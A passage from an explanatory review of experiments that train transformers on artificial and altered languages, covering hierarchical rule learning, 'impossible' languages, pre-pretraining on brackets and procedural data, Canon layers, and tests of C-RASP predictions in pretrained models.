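This helps to reconcile the studies. The questions in the training set fit both rules, but the statements contain evidence that English groups words into phrases. A language model has to predict those statements, whereas a sequence-to-sequence network only has to read them or copy them, and it can copy them by looking up each word. Even a language model tends to learn the linear rule first, so a researcher who stops training early will see only that rule.

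The explanation is incomplete. In one of Ahuja's settings, 12-layer networks processed the statement and the output in a single decoder but had to predict only the output. Three of the five networks learned the hierarchical rule perfectly. Predicting the statement makes the rule much easier to learn, but is apparently not essential.

Qin and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of statement. In some networks the held-out score settled at either 100 or 0 per cent, depending on the random start. In the others it kept swinging during training, even though performance on familiar sentences was steady. The swings were most common with intermediate mixtures. Separately, when the data contained only a few distinct sentence structures, the networks memorised them and did not settle on either rule.

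Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a trade-off between simplicity and fit explains why varied data favour the hierarchical rule. They wrote grammars by hand for a verb-agreement task and gave each two scores. The first is the logarithm of the grammar's prior probability, which is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The second is the logarithm of the probability that the grammar assigns to the training data. They ranked the grammars by the sum of the two scores, with values closer to zero being better.

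| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Sum, 120 patterns | Sum, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Any word type may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The linear grammar fits the varied data slightly better, but it needs 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar, because it has to repeat the same phrase patterns in different positions. With only 12 patterns, the crude grammar in the last row has the best total. Transformers trained on the varied data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly, while those trained on the 12 patterns scored about 50 per cent, showing no preference for either rule. The match between the grammars' totals and the transformers' behaviour is encouraging, but two data sets are limited evidence for a general claim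 about what transformers find simple.

### Languages that no one speaks

Some rules that are easy to state occur in no known human language. For example, no known language marks a verb as singular or plural by placing a marker exactly four words after it. Chomsky argues that the human capacity for language rules such patterns out. In 2023 he and two co-authors claimed that language models can learn these "impossible" languages as easily as possible ones, and are therefore irrelevant to linguistics. Hunter (2025), a linguist sympathetic to Chomsky's approach, argues that if language models succeed at languages that humans cannot learn, that counts against the hypothesis that human linguistic capacities resemble a language model.

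The claim rested partly on a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, which Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes. They altered English text in three ways and trained an older type of neural network on each version. On a grammar test, these networks were nearly as accurate as one trained on ordinary English.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) repeated the idea with transformers the size of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model. They made about a dozen altered versions of English. The table shows some of the alterations applied to "she reads long books every night".

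| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sentence | night every books long reads she |
| Reverse everything after a random point | she reads night every books long |
| Swap the second and third word in each group of three | she long reads books night every |
| Put a number marker four words after the verb ("word hop") | she read long books every night S |

Another version shuffled each sentence at random, which, unlike the other changes, destroys information. Six different words can be arranged in 720 orders, so shuffling them adds at most log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits of uncertainty that no learner could remove. Poor performance on this version is therefore not evidence of a preference for human languages. The other versions carry the same information as English, so a perfect predictor could predict them just as well.

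The transformer trained on ordinary English learned faster and ended with better predictions than those trained on most of the altered versions. The one trained on word hop did about as well overall, because word hop changes only how verbs show number and leaves most predictions unaffected. When Kallini and colleagues tested the number marker specifically, word hop was clearly harder than ordinary English too.

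They explain some of the differences by information locality, which is the tendency for words that help predict one another to appear close together. Someya and colleagues' experiments on local entropy, described above, support this explanation. It implies that the models favor nearby evidence, which happens to be useful in real languages, but not that they know grammar as such.

### Objections to the comparison

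The control language for word hop, called "no hop", puts the number marker directly after the verb. In Hunter's example, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean S his very messy bookshelf" in no hop and "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" in word hop. The two languages differ in whether the learner must count words, but also in how far the marker is from the verb, and the greater distance alone could make word hop harder.

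A fairer comparison would use a rule that is based on phrases but puts the marker just as far from the verb. In Hunter's sentence, the marker comes four words after the verb and also directly after the object, so the sentence fits both a counting rule and a phrase rule. A similar ambiguity arises in question formation. According to Quanta Magazine, Hunter has proposed comparing word hop with a new artificial language that is more like real ones. He suspects that the new language will be harder for networks to learn than word hop, the reverse of the human preference.

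Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, question whether the original result holds generally. They used the same method with more languages and more alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. They then applied what they call a more lenient test, checking whether any measure taken from the learning curves separates the natural languages as a group from the impossible ones. They found no systematic separation and concluded that GPT-2 fails to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

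Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) had reached a milder conclusion in *Anything Goes?*, which tested GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families. The model could largely make the distinction, and the paper takes what it calls "a more moderate stance" on whether language models can inform the study of human learning.

The disagreement makes more sense if the networks respond to local predictability rather than to whether a human language is possible. The results would then depend on which alterations a researcher tests. Alterations that scatter related words would seem impossible to learn well, while those that keep related words together would seem harmless, regardless of whether linguists consider the resulting languages possible.

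Full reversal, for example, raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1 per cent in *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presumably because neighbouring words stay next to each other. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity relative to unaltered English.

| Increase in perplexity (%) | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
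| Full reversal | 1.1 | −0.5 | – |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Even- and odd-numbered words separated | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |

The table does not establish Jia and colleagues' conclusion that larger models can master impossible languages because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. The Llama and Qwen models had been extensively pretrained before they were trained further on the altered text. A model that knows English well needs to learn only how the order has changed, which is easier than learning the language from nothing.

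Size by itself had little effect until the largest model. The increase for the fixed shuffle was 21.8 per cent for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 22.5 per cent for the one with 7 billion. The larger drop is between GPT-2 and the newer families, which differ in much more than size. Researchers would have to train large models on the altered languages from the start to separate the effect of size from that of prior knowledge of English.

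### Judging sentences and producing them

Most of this dispute concerns perplexity and speed of learning. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) argue that neither measure explains why a language would not exist, because a language that takes somewhat longer to learn could still survive. They trained GPT-2-style models on altered English and tested two abilities whose absence might better explain why such a language does not exist.

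One ability tested was telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a small detail that makes one ungrammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Performance declined only gradually as the alterations became more severe, and the decline depended on the language's information locality.

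The models had pronounced failures in the other ability, producing sentences. They produced substantially fewer good sentences at longer lengths. A modest loss of accuracy per word could cause this, because errors accumulate along a sentence.

Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages might be missing because speakers could not produce them reliably enough to pass them on. Children would then learn from faulty sentences, and the language would change. This hypothesis concerns communities of speakers, so the failures of individual transformers can make it plausible but cannot confirm it.

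The distinction between abilities may also partly explain why the earlier studies disagree. Mitchell and Bowers used a grammar test and found little difference between altered and ordinary English, while Kallini and colleagues found a clear difference in word prediction. The two studies used different types of network, but the BLiMP result suggests that the choice of test also mattered.

### Languages that differ only in word order

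Reordering English words usually breaks up phrases, which makes the result unlike any real language in several ways at once. A more controlled approach is to build complete languages that differ in only a few word-order choices. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) uses 96 such languages. Three choices set the order of subject, verb and object, which allows six consistent arrangements. Four more two-way choices, such as whether adjectives precede nouns, give 16 versions of each arrangement, or 96 languages in total.

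All the languages use made-up words and mark subjects with *ga* and objects with *o*. With English words in place of the made-up ones, "Kim said that John touched Lisa" becomes "Kim ga said that John ga touch Lisa o" in the language closest to English. In the one closest to Japanese, it becomes "Kim ga John ga Lisa o touch that said".

Earlier experiments found that some networks have lower perplexity on word orders common among the world's languages. This could mean that general learning biases help shape human languages. But those experiments presented the training sentences in random order. El-Naggar and colleagues instead trained the networks in six stages, starting with three-word sentences and ending with eight-word ones, to roughly imitate how a child takes in simple sentences first. Each later stage also included a small sample of the shorter sentences. The table shows average perplexity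 for transformers on new sentences of 11 to 20 words.

| Basic order | Random training order | Short sentences first |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–object–verb | 102.3 | 95.1 |
| Subject–verb–object | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| Verb–subject–object | 107.6 | 106.2 |
| Verb–object–subject | 97.9 | 96.2 |
| Object–verb–subject | 104.0 | 89.9 |
| Object–subject–verb | 99.4 | 112.9 |

Object–subject–verb went from one of the easier orders to the hardest, although the languages and the architecture were the same. Object–verb–subject, one of the world's rarest orders, rose to second easiest.

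LSTMs changed even more on sentences of the training length. Across the 96 languages, their perplexities under the two schedules had a correlation of only 0.04, so how easy a language was under one schedule barely predicted how easy it was under the other. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, because runs with the same schedule generally agreed more closely than runs with different schedules.

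The preference for common word orders persisted in all three architectures on the longest sentences. On shorter ones, training on short sentences first often weakened the preference, and in simple recurrent networks it reversed on sentences of 9 or 10 words. El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that if short-to-long training is a good model of how children learn, earlier studies may have overestimated how well networks' preferences match the world's languages. Otherwise, the mismatch may only show that sentence length is too crude a way to imitate children's learning.

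*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2026) stays closer to real text, using counterfactual versions of English and Japanese to test the boundary between plausible and implausible word orders. Language models learned the subtly implausible versions more slowly than the plausible ones, but on some measures they eventually did about as well on both, so the final scores on those measures don't reveal the preference for plausible word orders.

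### Realism and control

Altered English keeps the vocabulary, subject matter and uneven word frequencies of real text, which bracket languages and languages generated by random automata lack. But the lowest possible loss is unknown, as it was for the English sentences in Jumelet and Zuidema's study, so researchers can compare a model trained on altered English with one trained on the original but can't tell how close either is to that minimum.

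An alteration also changes many things at once. Shuffling English changes the distance between related words and breaks up phrases, and the way the model splits text into tokens may also matter. The 96 word-order languages avoid much of this, but they use made-up words and training sentences of at most eight words. Researchers know the grammar behind the question-formation data completely, yet they took several years to notice that the sentences to be copied were influencing which rule the model learned. Knowing the full grammar let Qin and colleagues discover this by removing one kind of sentence and leaving everything else in place.

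### Transformers and children

If a transformer learns the hierarchical rule, then at least one kind of learner can do so without built-in trees. This doesn't show that children learn it that way, because they might have an innate bias even if they hear enough evidence to learn the rule without one. Transformers also train under very different conditions from children. In Ahuja's question experiments, the network went through the same 100,000 examples 24 times, and the largest language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime.

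The networks' failures are no easier to apply to children. McCoy and colleagues warned that their networks lacked cues that children have, such as intonation and the situation in which someone speaks. Children may also be more inclined than networks to apply what they learn from one construction to another. Some linguists maintain that children do hear questions that settle the matter, in which case the experiment leaves out evidence that they receive.

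Another difficulty with research on impossible languages is that calling a language impossible is a hypothesis about what people can learn. Some rules appear in no recorded language, but this may be because children cannot learn them, because they make communication unreliable, or because of historical accident. Experiments on transformers cannot decide between these explanations, since transformers may struggle with a rule for reasons unrelated to why human languages lack it.

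## Whether sandbox training helps with natural language

Researchers can train a network on an artificial language before training it on ordinary text. If it then learns the text faster than a network that starts from random weights, the two kinds of data must share something that the weights can store. The first phase is called "pre-pretraining" because "pretraining" already means the long training on text that follows. In most of these experiments, researchers replace the vectors for the artificial symbols with new ones for words, so whatever carries over must be in the attention and feed-forward layers.

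### Nested and crossing brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Pretrain on just structure*, used this method to ask which kinds of structure prepare a learner for English. They trained networks of the GPT-2 small design on one of four languages with 500 symbols each:

- nested brackets;
- brackets that must balance but may cross;
- random symbols in which every block of ten occurs twice in a row;
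- purely random symbols.

They then trained each network on 65 million tokens of Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity. The random language gave the worst result. Repeated blocks helped somewhat, and both bracket languages helped much more. Crossing brackets did better than nested ones, although the researchers had made the distances between matching brackets similar in both. They concluded that recursion, in which phrases contain phrases of the same kind, is not necessarily the best preparation for learning a language, even though some linguists consider it the core of human language ability.

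Symbol frequencies mattered too. In human languages a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Artificial languages with similarly uneven frequencies were better preparation than those whose symbols were all equally common, whatever the grammar. This is surprising because no artificial symbol corresponded to any English word.

The study compares structures with one another and doesn't show that training on any of them reduces the amount of data a network needs. The networks processed about 2.6 billion artificial tokens, roughly 40 times the number of English tokens. The baseline, training first on random strings, was also weak. Later work found that it leaves a network worse off than having no first phase.

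### Hierarchy and C-RASP

That later work was by Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They proposed that a useful artificial language needs two properties. It should have hierarchical structure, as natural language does, and it should be definable in C-RASP, the counting language that predicts which tasks transformers extend to longer strings. They tested four languages:

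| Language | Example | Hierarchical, in their view | Definable in C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | yes | yes |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | yes | no |
| k-Shuffle Dyck (brackets may cross) | ([{])} | yes | yes |
| Copying | 123123 | no | no |

k-Dyck with two or more kinds of bracket is outside C-RASP because a recogniser must remember the order of all the unclosed brackets. For n brackets, that takes memory proportional to n, while C-RASP's counts need only about log n. Copying has the same problem. If brackets may cross, a recogniser needs only one count for each kind.

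Hu and colleagues used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models. They trained it on an artificial language for 500 to 4,000 steps and then on web text for 10,000 steps, or roughly 665 million tokens. The table shows the results for each language at its best training duration. The controls all had 500 steps.

| First phase | Loss on web text | Loss on repeated lists | Natural steps replaced per artificial step |
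|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 3.393 | – |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.373 | 3.01 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.338 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 3.297 | 7.15 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 3.341 | −0.25 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 3.354 | 6.65 |
| Random bits | 3.810 | 3.416 | −6.60 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 3.409 | −5.97 |

The last column gives the number of training steps on text that each step on an artificial language replaces. Hu and colleagues give the example of a network that reaches some loss after 10,000 steps on text alone, and another that reaches the same loss after 500 steps on an artificial language and 6,000 on text. The 500 artificial-language steps replace 4,000 text steps, so the rate is 4,000/500 = 8. The total falls from 10,000 steps to 6,500, or 35 per cent fewer.

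For all three bracket languages, the benefit of artificial training rose to a peak and then shrank, as further steps made the network worse at learning text. The peak came at about 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and 1,000 for k-Dyck. Training on copying did not help at any duration. Training on random strings did harm, which rules out the idea that a warm-up on any data is useful.

To check whether the bracket rule itself mattered, Hu and colleagues generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that matched only the frequencies of its single symbols, pairs or triples. All three were worse preparation than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, though the imitation based on triples came closest.

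They then repeated the main test with a model of one billion parameters. Trained only on text, the model saw 1.63 billion tokens. When it first trained on about 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. It also did better on the BLiMP grammar test.

The results support the hypothesis less clearly than the ranking suggests. k-Dyck lacks one of the two properties, yet its final loss differs from k-Shuffle Dyck's by only 0.002, far less than the variation of about 0.015 between runs. Both languages replaced about 3,570 steps of text, and their exchange rates differ by a factor of two only because k-Dyck needed twice as many steps to reach its peak. 1-Dyck has both properties but did worse than k-Dyck, though this may be because its vocabulary has only two symbols.

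The row for other web text fits the theory least well. There, the first phase was 500 steps on more text of the same kind, followed by a restart of the learning-rate schedule. These 500 steps replaced about 3,300 later ones. Because both phases used the same kind of text, the text itself can't account for a ratio of more than six to one. The ratio must partly reflect the two-phase procedure and the slow progress late in training, when a tiny improvement in loss takes thousands of steps. k-Shuffle Dyck did beat this control, but by much less than it beat having no first phase.

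### Procedural data, cellular automata and logic

Several teams have since obtained similar gains from data without brackets. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, used the inputs and outputs of simple algorithms, which they call procedural data. One task removes duplicates from a sequence, another sorts it, and a third, called union, merges two sequences and drops the duplicates, so that 1 2 and 2 3 become 1 2 3. A model with 124 million parameters, first trained on 2.1 million tokens of this data, reached its usual loss on web text with 55 per cent of the usual amount of text. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, first trained on 82 million procedural tokens, needed 66 per cent of the usual web text. A similar model trained on computer code needed 75 per cent of the usual code.

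Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used training data that was less like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state together, each according to its neighbours' states. Here the grid had 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule. Each training sequence showed a grid evolving under a new rule. The transformer had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one, so the task is a form of in-context learning.

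Models with up to 3 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of these grids reached a perplexity on text about 4 to 6 per cent lower than models trained from scratch. They also matched the from-scratch models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. The grids worked better as a first phase than k-Dyck and even 1.6 billion tokens of natural text, a comparison that had been less favourable in Hu's work. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. On school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

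All of these models were trained on far less text than commercial ones. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) trained a small model for much longer relative to its size. The next table compares the largest text runs with the original bracket experiment. The percentages come from different collections of text, so only large differences mean much.

| Study | First phase | Parameters | Tokens of text | Tokens per parameter | Reduction in perplexity |
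|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | crossing brackets | 160 million | 0.67 billion | 4 | 3.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | union | 1.3 billion | 6.6 billion | 5 | 5.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | cellular automata | 3 billion | 98 billion | 33 | about 6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | nested and crossing brackets | 254 million | about 100 billion | about 390 | 1.0% |

The benefit of brackets was much smaller in the long training run. One possible explanation is that a network with plenty of text eventually learns most of what it would have learned from the brackets. But too much bracket training also does harm, and Cheng and colleagues used about 2.5 billion tokens in the first phase, some 75 times the amount that worked best for Hu. They could do only one full run per condition. In Lee and colleagues' study, however, the improvement lasted throughout 98 billion tokens of text. None of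 these studies tested whether the benefit lasts over the trillions of tokens used to train the largest models.

### Grammar, retrieval or better starting weights

Hierarchical languages don't consistently help most, and the gains don't consistently appear on tests of grammar, as we would expect if artificial languages helped by teaching grammar. Some tasks that help, such as sorting and removing duplicates, involve no hierarchy. Crossing brackets may not be hierarchical either. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky chose them as an example of structure without recursion, while Hu and colleagues count essentially the same language as hierarchical. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, k-Shuffle Dyck raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 71.0 to 71.8 per cent, about the size of the variation between runs. Union raised the score of Jiang's largest model from 73.2 to 75.5 per cent, but in the long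 runs of Cheng and colleagues, all the models levelled off at around 80 per cent.

A better candidate is the skill of finding and reusing earlier symbols. To match a closing bracket, a network must find the earlier opening one, and to remove duplicates, it must check whether each symbol has already occurred. In Hu's experiments, training on k-Shuffle Dyck reduced the loss on repeated lists of words by 0.096, more than twice the reduction on text in general. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads resembling induction heads in networks trained on automata as in networks with random weights. Training on text also produces induction heads, so training on automata may only make them form sooner.

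Retrieval can't be the whole explanation either. Training on copied strings made Hu's model better at repeated lists but no better at text. Jiang and colleagues tested retrieval directly with a tiny two-layer network that had to find one of 30 stored values. Accuracy was 11 per cent without a first phase, 98 per cent after nested brackets with four kinds, 10 per cent after union, and 7 per cent after crossing brackets with four kinds. Yet union and crossing brackets are among the best preparations for text, so retrieval accuracy in this test did not match usefulness for text. A two-layer network may, however, be a poor guide to a larger one.

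The benefit of the first phase seems to depend on how the trained weights are arranged, and not only on their having a convenient size for later training, at least for the gains that two teams tested. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit disappeared. Adding random noise to the weights also reduced it, and forcing attention to be more selective did not reproduce it. They ran these checks only on small algorithmic tasks. For text, Lee and colleagues found that training first on automata worked better than an initialisation that imitates simple statistics of trained weights.

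None of the three explanations accounts for all the results, and there is no reason to expect one to. Lee and colleagues found that the best automata for web text had more complex dynamics than the best ones for code, which suggests that different kinds of artificial data help with different things.

### Canon layers

Sandbox experiments can also improve a language model by showing which design to use, even when none of their trained weights are reused. The clearest example is *Physics of Language Models*, the series in which Allen-Zhu and Li studied phrase structure in context-free grammars. Part 4.1 (2025) develops the idea of uniform attention from the grammar study into a component called a Canon layer.

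In a standard transformer, a position can get information about its neighbours only through attention, even if it just needs the previous symbol. A Canon layer supplies this information directly by adding a learned weighted sum of h(t), h(t−1), h(t−2) and h(t−3) to h(t), the vector at position t. It could, for instance, do the copying that the first layer does in a two-layer induction head.

Components similar to Canon layers already existed in some other architectures, but the sandbox helped to show how much they matter and where to put them. Part 4.1 tested models with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks that require abilities such as multi-step reasoning and knowledge of hierarchical structure. On these tasks, Canon layers roughly doubled the depth of reasoning the models could manage. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, the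 improvement was mostly too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. A researcher who had tested only on real text at that scale might reasonably have dropped the idea.

Part 4.2 (2026) of Allen-Zhu and Li's series tests the prediction at larger scales, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens of text. It compares eight pairs of transformers that differ only in whether they have the Canon design. In every pair, the Canon version had the higher average score over 13 standard benchmarks. The table gives the scores for models trained on one trillion tokens.

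| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, standard → Canon (%) | MMLU, a test of general knowledge, standard → Canon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 |

At 8 billion parameters, the Canon version needed about 30 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. The layers increase the parameter count by at most 0.15 per cent and, in an optimised implementation, make each training step 2 to 3 per cent longer.

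The Canon design also changes the position encoding, applying it to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions, so these benchmark comparisons do not isolate the contribution of the layers. The evidence is otherwise strong by this field's standards, because the prediction was made before the large runs and held in every pair.

The large runs also exposed a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. The models read three statements, each giving a person's birth year, and three more, each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of the first three people. They then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing is right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did best, at about 50 per cent, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. The sandbox had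 already distinguished architectures on this kind of multi-step retrieval, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run. An 8-billion-parameter run costs around $100,000.

Canon layers and pre-pretraining support different conclusions. The success of Canon layers shows that designs can rank the same way on real text as on synthetic tasks. It does not show that the trained networks process the two in the same way, because moving information between neighbouring tokens is useful for almost any sequence.

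### Lower loss and shared mechanisms

Lower loss after pre-pretraining shows that the first phase left the weights better suited to learning text. To test whether the network reuses what it learned about brackets, Hu and colleagues trained it on k-Shuffle Dyck and searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the brackets. They then trained the complete network on text and replaced the output of each head outside that half with its average. The network predicted text much better with only these "bracket heads" than with a random half of the heads or the half that had mattered least for brackets. It did worse than the complete network, so other heads had become useful too.

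This is good evidence that the same parts of the network matter for both kinds of data, but weaker evidence that they do the same thing for both. Thousands of training steps on text may have changed what a head computes, and may simply have built on whichever heads were already well organised. To settle this, researchers would have to follow individual heads through training and test whether, say, a head that matches brackets later links a verb to its subject.

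The teams also disagree about which parts of the network carry the benefit. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network after training on automata, resetting attention did the most damage, and keeping the feed-forward layers made learning from web text harder. Jiang and colleagues found instead that carrying over only the feed-forward layers worked best for web text. The model then needed 42 per cent of the usual text, compared with 55 per cent when they kept everything. The artificial data were different, so both results may be right. If so, similar improvements in loss come from different parts of the network.

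Two networks can have the same loss but differ in what they have learned. Besides brackets, Cheng and colleagues tried a first phase of training on logical derivations, in which the model receives premises such as "P implies Q" and "P" and has to write the next step of a proof. After 100 billion tokens of text, the bracket and logic models both had a perplexity of 11.074. But on 17 tests of skills such as forming words and understanding short passages, the logic model averaged 87.4 per cent and the bracket model 80.3, while a model with no first phase averaged 77.3. The choice of tests may have favoured the models with a first phase, because the researchers kept only tests on which at least one of those models reached 80 per cent. That would not explain the gap between the logic and bracket models, but the gap might be due to chance, since each model was trained only once.

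## Whether sandbox predictions hold in large pretrained models

Large language models have many more layers than the networks in most sandbox experiments and train on far more varied data, so the limits of small transformers might not matter for them. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing C-RASP's predictions about longer strings with the behaviour of models already trained on ordinary text.

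### Retrieval and copying

In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query symbol, and must give the symbol next to an occurrence of the query. In the copying tasks, it must repeat the whole string, forwards or backwards.

| Task | String | Query | Answer | C-RASP program exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the only occurrence | k a b m a c | b | m | yes |
| Left of the only occurrence | k a b m a c | b | a | yes |
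| Right of the first occurrence | k a b m a c | a | b | yes |
| Left of the first occurrence | k a b m a c | a | k | yes |
| Right of the last occurrence | k a b m a c | a | c | no |
| Left of the last occurrence | k a b m a c | a | m | no |
| Copy forwards, no repeated symbols | k a b m | – | k a b m | yes |
| Copy backwards, no repeated symbols | k a b m | – | m b a k | yes |
| Copy forwards, repeats allowed | k a b a | – | k a b a | no |
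| Copy backwards, repeats allowed | k a b a | – | a b a k | no |

The version of C-RASP used here can also check which symbol comes just before a position. The predictions depend on whether the task uses the first or last occurrence of a symbol, but not on direction. At each position, a decoder can compute whether the symbol there has appeared before, but not whether it will appear again. Finding what followed the last occurrence is essentially the flip-flop task.

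Copying a string is harder when symbols repeat, because the symbol the network has just written may not determine the next one. In k a b m a c, "a" is followed by b the first time and c the second, so after writing "a" the network can continue from the wrong place.

Small transformers trained from scratch on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150 behaved as predicted, except when they used rotary position encoding, as many current models do. With that encoding, training directly on copying strings with no repeated symbols did not give perfect results on longer strings. The researchers instead applied a trained retrieval network repeatedly. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training on copying finds them.

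### Prompted models

Veitsman and colleagues then prompted the open models Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion). Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a new string of 10 to 50 letters and digits.

Every model was better at retrieving the symbol to the right of the query than the one to its left, and better at copying forwards than backwards, although the theory predicts no difference in either case. The differences appeared even when the prompt contained only examples, so they were not due simply to words like "right" and "forward". Models also did badly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which should be easy according to the theory, and copied strings with repeated symbols forwards almost perfectly, which should be hard.

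The copying result does not refute the theory, because the theory is about strings longer than those in training, and fifty symbols is very short compared with the texts these models trained on. Random strings of this length are also easy for a model to copy without tracking its exact position. If the symbols are drawn uniformly from the 62 letters and digits, fewer than 1 per cent of 50-symbol strings repeat any run of three symbols, so an attention head that matched the last three symbols would nearly always find the right continuation.

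The poor retrieval scores are also hard to interpret because they varied a lot between prompts. Models did best when the prompt included a mathematical definition of the task and a worked example, so some failures may reflect trouble interpreting the instructions.

To test copying on longer text, the researchers generated 1,500 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler, and cut them off at 500 tokens. They shuffled words and repeated sentences, which left only about 70 different tokens in each paragraph. About 32 of these were ambiguous, meaning that different tokens followed them in different places. With the same prompts, even the smaller models had copied passages of similar length from new research papers without error. On Lorem Ipsum they made errors, almost all of which began at an ambiguous token. In one case the original sentence ended after "magnam",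 but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph.

The theory predicts this kind of error. But an ambiguous token occurs at least twice, so ambiguous tokens probably fill more than their share of the 500 positions, and many errors would begin at them by chance. The researchers examined what the errors looked like and did not measure how often copying failed.

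The preference for the forward direction also affected a more practical task. The models received a list of 10 to 25 changes to a program, newest first, and had to either copy the list or reverse it. Llama models were almost perfect at copying and less accurate at reversing. Qwen models got at most about 10 per cent of the lists right, even with only five changes.

### Fine-tuned models

Prompting cannot show whether a failure comes from the architecture or from what the model learned in pretraining. Veitsman and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. For copying, these lengths include both the string and its copy. In the retrieval tests, the query symbol occurred only in the first half of the string, so the model could not succeed by checking only the most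 recent symbols.

As the theory predicted, the model remained perfect on longer inputs for all six tasks with a C-RASP program and lost accuracy on the four without one. The difference between directions largely disappeared. Prompted models' trouble with first occurrences and backward retrieval probably came from pretraining, since some targeted training removed it in GPT-2. Training did not remove the difficulty with last occurrences and repeated symbols.

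The researchers reported only runs in which the training loss reached zero, so the results don't show how often training succeeds. They also fine-tuned only one model, which used the absolute position encoding that the theorem assumes.

### Heads for each direction

An induction head finds the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Veitsman and colleagues proposed that retrieval to the left uses a mirror image of it, an anti-induction head. Both need an earlier layer in which each position copies the symbol before it:

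| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | k | a | b | m |
| Previous symbol, copied by an earlier layer | – | k | a | b |

If the query is b, an induction head finds b in the bottom row and returns the symbol above it, m. An anti-induction head finds b in the row of symbols and returns the copied symbol below it, a.

In the pretrained models, induction heads were stronger than anti-induction heads. Fine-tuning on forward copying strengthened the induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads. When the researchers disabled induction heads, forward copying collapsed but backward copying hardly changed. Disabling anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that forward and backward copying depend on different heads.

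It is less certain why pretraining favours induction heads. The researchers suggest that induction is the more natural task, which makes sense for models trained to predict the next token, but they did not analyse the pretraining data. Their explanation also doesn't cover the failure on first occurrences, because that task needs a way to ignore later occurrences as well as a suitable head.

### Attention sinks

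Another way to test a sandbox is to explain a mechanism in a small network and then look for it in a large one. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) did this for attention sinks in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. In many heads of large language models, most of the attention goes to the first token, even when it only marks the start of the text. These heads copy an unusually small vector from that token, so the attention has little effect.

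The sandbox task, Bigram-Backcopy, begins each string with a start marker and usually draws the next character from a Markov chain based on Shakespeare's text. After one of three trigger characters ("t", "e" or the space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger, so "ht" continues with "h".

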